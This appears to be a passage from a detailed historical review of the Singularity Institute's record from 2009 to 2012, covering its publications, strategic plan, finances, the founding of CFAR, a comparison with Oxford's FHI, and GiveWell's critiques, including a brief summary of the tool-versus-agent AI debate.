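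Supporters had no way to check this. The newsletter referred them to an existing paper, "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", but described the new design as much more comprehensive. Later events make the claim look far too optimistic. In February 2011 staff told Karnofsky they were "still trying to lay the basic groundwork" for a project to build a Friendly AI. They also said the institute had changed direction a lot. Yudkowsky, for example, had been creating a programming language called Flare before he decided it solved the wrong problem.

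The list of papers and talks for 2009, which Reinhart reproduced, is much easier to check because it gives titles and, for nearly all of them, the place of presentation. It has ten entries, counting each title once. Four are papers that staff and fellows presented at academic conferences on computing and philosophy, and one is a paper on expected utility by Peter de Blanc, a Visiting Fellow. The other five are talks, four of them at the institute's own Summit, where an invitation is not evidence of what outsiders thought of the work.

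The institute's other achievements that year were founding Less Wrong, starting the Visiting Fellows programme and completing the Sequences, Yudkowsky's roughly million-word series of essays on rationality. Of these, Less Wrong comes closest to showing an effect. Kaj Sotala's *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010* (2011) reports that the site had received more than a million unique visitors by the end of 2010. This is evidence of the site's reach, but not of what visitors did afterwards.

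The results of the Visiting Fellows programme are harder to determine. The institute's website named 27 fellows, and staff described the programme to Karnofsky as mostly a way to bring in interesting people for a few months. Muehlhauser said in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* that Jasen Murray, who ran the programme, had resigned at the end of summer 2011.

In its 2011 fundraising letters, the institute claimed seven papers since the start of 2010 and more than 900 Summit attendees. Readers could look for the papers but had to trust the institute on attendance. Reinhart's attendance figures are not an independent check, because he took them from the institute's tax returns.

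### The 2011 plan a year later

The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) lists twenty numbered goals in three groups. Muehlhauser commented on each goal in July 2012. The plan had no deadlines, but he remembered hoping to achieve most of it by the end of 2012.

| Group of goals | Total | Met | Partly met or in progress | Little or nothing done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly AI research | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
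| Finding people, money and support | 9 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Running the organisation | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

This count is generous. For example, it includes the website goal, although the institute had skipped two of the goal's five parts (articles for other sites and high-quality videos) because they were not worth the cost at its level of funding.

The institute did worst on research, its main purpose. Recruitment was the only research goal it met. It added about half a dozen research associates, in line with the four to eight it had planned, and hired nearly a dozen remote researchers. Muehlhauser said he had never expected to be solving the open problems of Friendly AI by the end of 2012. He was less satisfied with the work on estimating AI risk and would have liked to hire someone for it.

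The institute had also made little or no progress on two of the nine goals in the second group. It had not begun applying for grants, because Muehlhauser thought the institute needed to be "fixed up" first. It had done little to reach the general public, and Yudkowsky's books on rationality were on hold. Under the plan, Yudkowsky was to finish those books and return to Friendly AI research even if donations did not grow.

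Yudkowsky's series "Open Problems in Friendly AI" was also late. Muehlhauser had said that it would start appearing in late August 2012. More than a year later, in Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said that one of his next tasks was to describe "a bunch of open problems in Friendly AI", perhaps with a first draft on Facebook.

The most precise part of the plan was a list of nine transparency goals based on guidelines from Charity Navigator, which rates American charities. The institute had met six by July 2012. It had put its tax returns online, named its board members, and published policies on conflicts of interest, whistleblowers, officers' pay and privacy. It was working on a record-keeping policy, and an independent audit was further off. It had dropped the goal of having five independent board members because it thought a smaller board would be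 more efficient.

All six completed goals involved publishing something on a website. These publications were useful, especially the tax returns, but the audit and the independent board members would have helped outsiders more in checking how the institute was run.

The missing audit came up again that summer in the comments on Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012). One reader said a friend studying accounting would never donate to a charity without audited accounts. Muehlhauser answered that an audit cost money and invited worried donors to earmark donations for one. Yudkowsky added that the institute had recently passed an IRS audit, which would have reassured donors somewhat about its taxes.

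### The claim about peer-reviewed papers

In his July 2012 review of the plan, Muehlhauser wrote that the institute had "more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all past years combined". In May he had described these papers as "coming in 2012", so his count may have included some that had not yet appeared.

Whether the claim is true depends on what counts as peer-reviewed. Muehlhauser described the earlier total as "very few", in which case a handful of new papers would be enough. But the 2009 list alone has four conference papers, and Yudkowsky had written at least two chapters for an academic book, *Global Catastrophic Risks*. If all of those count, the institute needed at least seven publications in 2012 to exceed the earlier total. Sotala found eleven items from 2008 to 2010 under "recent publications" on the institute's website, and if those all count, it needed at least twelve.

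Muehlhauser's reply to Karnofsky cites at least three 2012 works by the institute's staff and remote researchers. One of them, *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012), is a chapter in an academic book and argues that human values are too complex to specify easily for a machine. Three papers would support the claim only if the earlier papers were counted very strictly. The claim may well be right, since he probably did not cite everything the institute had produced, but he did not publish a list of the papers he was comparing.

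### "Pretty bad shape"

Muehlhauser also wrote that the institute had been "in pretty bad shape" when he and Louie Helm, later its development director, arrived as interns in April 2011. The plan published four months later did not suggest this. In its opening letter, Vassar described the institute as a leader in its field since 2000 and looked forward to continuing that leadership.

In May 2012 Muehlhauser wrote that before September 2011 the institute had no working donor database, hardly tracked what its projects cost, and ignored its accountant's recommendations. When he became executive director and phoned the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. He had felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate. He did not think lack of money explained most of these problems, since many of the solutions were cheap and appeared in a beginner's guide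 to running a non-profit.

The new director had an interest in making the past look bad, and some of his comparison was unfair. He listed the strategic plan among the improvements made since September 2011, although it is dated August. He did acknowledge that Willey had started monthly board meetings in February 2010 and monthly financial reports that December. But the admission was embarrassing for an organisation during a fundraising drive, and Yudkowsky did not dispute the main point. He wrote that he had never claimed to be good at managing people, and that this was why he "kept trying to have other people doing it".

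### Why the institute created the Center for Applied Rationality

In 2011 the institute ran two courses in rationality, a "Minicamp" and the longer Boot Camp. In the strategic plan it proposed that a new organisation take over such teaching so that the institute could focus on Friendly AI research. Muehlhauser said that supporters also wanted more research and less recruiting, and that he had been fighting for the same change since becoming director.

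Muehlhauser also said in internal discussions that he wanted to launch the Center partly because the institute's own staff needed to become more rational. He thought its leaders had often been "pretty irrational" about developing the organisation. He also thought the Center had more room to develop commercial products, which would have distracted the institute from its main work.

By July 2012 the Center had tax-exempt status and was running retreats. Muehlhauser called it perhaps the most impressive thing the institute had done that year, and outsiders could confirm that it existed and held courses. But launching it took time that the institute had meant to free for research. Muehlhauser said the institute was "a bit behind" where he had hoped, largely because it had put so much into the Center.

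### Reinhart's decision to donate

Reinhart was not affiliated with the institute and had never given it money, although before he began his examination he had pledged to pay for someone to attend its rationality course. He compared the returns for 2002–2009 with his expectations, which were that the institute and the Summit were both losing money, that Yudkowsky earned about $70,000, and that most of the funding came from many small donors. He wrote that he was "off base on all counts".

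The finances impressed him enough that he decided to give more than he had pledged. He worried most about the institute's heavy reliance on a few large donors. He also wanted a more detailed breakdown of programme costs and regular updates on the researchers' work. The institute later met the last request with its monthly progress reports.

He mainly judged how the institute handled its money. He thought highly of the Summit, and wrote that losing it would be "a blow to ensuring a safe future", a year and a half before the institute sold it. He had less information about the research. He listed papers without assessing them, and ended by asking how donors could verify the value of the core research in future.

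### The comparison with Oxford

Sotala tried to answer a similar question in September 2011 by comparing the institute with Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which studied large-scale risks and other questions about humanity's future. He looked only at concrete results from 2008 to 2010.

| | Singularity Institute | FHI |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 15, including working papers | 22 highlighted journal articles, plus 34 book chapters |
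| Citations of those papers | 1 | 59 for the journal articles, 39 of them for one article |
| Lectures and conference talks | not counted, but far fewer | 95 |
| Funding | $426,000 in 2008, $628,000 in 2009 | about $711,000 for the year to autumn 2009 |

Sotala concluded that FHI's achievements seemed "a lot more impressive overall", but he noted that papers from 2010 had not had much time to collect citations and that the Sequences might turn out to matter more than all the papers from both organisations. Money does not explain much of the difference, at least in 2009. FHI also worked on subjects unrelated to AI, and its most-cited article was about improving human mental abilities. Sotala later became one of the institute's remote researchers, so hostility probably does not explain his verdict.

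Muehlhauser, by then on the institute's staff, replied that the two organisations complemented each other. He said FHI had Oxford's prestige, while the Singularity Institute could do unusual things that attracted people, such as *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's popular fan fiction. He did not dispute the figures and called FHI's productivity "rather incredible".

### GiveWell's doubts

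Karnofsky was already sceptical in June 2010, when he wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried enormous risks and benefits but that he did not see the institute as a strong opportunity for donors. He was open to changing his mind and planned to attend that year's Summit.

When he interviewed the staff in February 2011, he told them he saw little he would call "impressive", meaning success at something many people had tried and few had managed. He suggested patents, commercial products and publications as examples, though he doubted the relevance of the institute's existing papers because they were in philosophy. He did not think the institute's mission required such things, but he thought that if its staff had the rare insight they would need, they should be able to show it in ways others could recognise.

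The staff called this a fair view for an outsider. They said they were trying to publish in academic journals and gain more prestigious affiliations. They were less keen on patents and products, because spreading knowledge useful for building general AI could be dangerous. Karnofsky suggested harmless areas such as speech recognition, but the staff were not persuaded.

They also mentioned the Persistent Problems Group, Vassar's idea for a panel of experts who would make sense of confusing research on subjects such as nutrition. The panel was meant to show the institute's competence, but it does not appear in the strategic plan published six months later.

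The staff's best evidence of outside support was Tallinn, who had searched the San Francisco Bay Area for someone with a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas and found nobody. Karnofsky agreed to talk to him, and GiveWell (2011) published the conversation. In it, Tallinn quoted Moshe Looks, who led work on general AI at Google, as telling AI developers to listen to Yudkowsky. Looks's remark is better evidence of an effect than a visitor count, because he worked in the field the institute was trying to influence. But Karnofsky got it from one of the institute's donors, and it does not show that Looks changed how he worked.

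### Karnofsky's 2012 critique and the replies

In May 2012 Karnofsky published a much longer critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, on Less Wrong. He advised donors who cared about human extinction to save their money for other organisations, because he thought withholding it from the institute would advance the institute's mission more than donating.

He had three objections to its case for Friendly AI. First, even if the institute built an AI that it and a hundred expert reviewers believed to be Friendly, he put the chance of disaster above 90%, because nobody would have tested the theory in practice. Second, he thought the institute had ignored a safer approach. A general AI might work as a "tool" that displays its conclusions, as Google Maps displays the best route but leaves the driving to the user, rather than as an "agent" that acts on them. Third, he thought the future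 of AI was so uncertain that the institute's theory would probably be irrelevant.

Muehlhauser, drawing partly on a separate post by Yudkowsky, agreed that Friendly AI was very hard but argued that not trying would be worse. He said that tool AI had hidden dangers of its own, so the world would need AI safety experts whichever approach it took, and that even if six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh might build an agent. He also said that Karnofsky had misunderstood the institute's plans, and that its research team would work out which research was likely to stay useful as AI developed, rather than commit to one design.

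The rest of the critique concerned the organisation. Karnofsky thought its arguments were weak, it had few impressive endorsements, and it rarely tested itself against objective standards. He saw no good evidence for its belief that it was more rational than others. He found that staff spent most of their time on things other than AI or Friendliness theory. He also called the 2009 theft a major failure of hiring or internal controls, and compared the amount stolen with that year's budget of $541,080.

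Muehlhauser had read a draft of the criticism and conceded much of it, agreeing that the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or ones the institute had not answered clearly in writing. He wrote that, as far as he knew, the institute "hasn't tried very hard to get" endorsements, although staff had told Karnofsky the year before that they were working on affiliations. He pointed instead to the latest edition of the leading AI textbook, which discussed Friendly AI over several pages. This is probably the best evidence of influence in the exchange, since the institute had not written the textbook and anyone could look it up.

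He explained the lack of research by saying that the institute had first had to build a movement, because a Friendly AI team would need at least a few million dollars a year and talented people who cared about the problem. He also said the institute had won court judgments for much of the stolen money and was seeking the rest, though a judgment does not guarantee payment.

Karnofsky had offered to read up to 50,000 words of official response, and the institute gave him just under 14,000. Some readers found the main reply thin. One summed up most of its arguments as "yes we are bad but we will improve". Karnofsky appreciated the replies but did not change his recommendation. He thought they described a broader mission than the one he had criticised, and that this called for a more impressive organisation. He also compared the institute with every charity that asked for donations, while Muehlhauser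 compared it mainly with others working on extinction risks.

Karnofsky expected some improvement and said he had a generally good impression of the new leadership. His advice to withhold money had no obvious effect on the institute's income. Contributions rose by about half in 2012, although they might have risen more without his advice.
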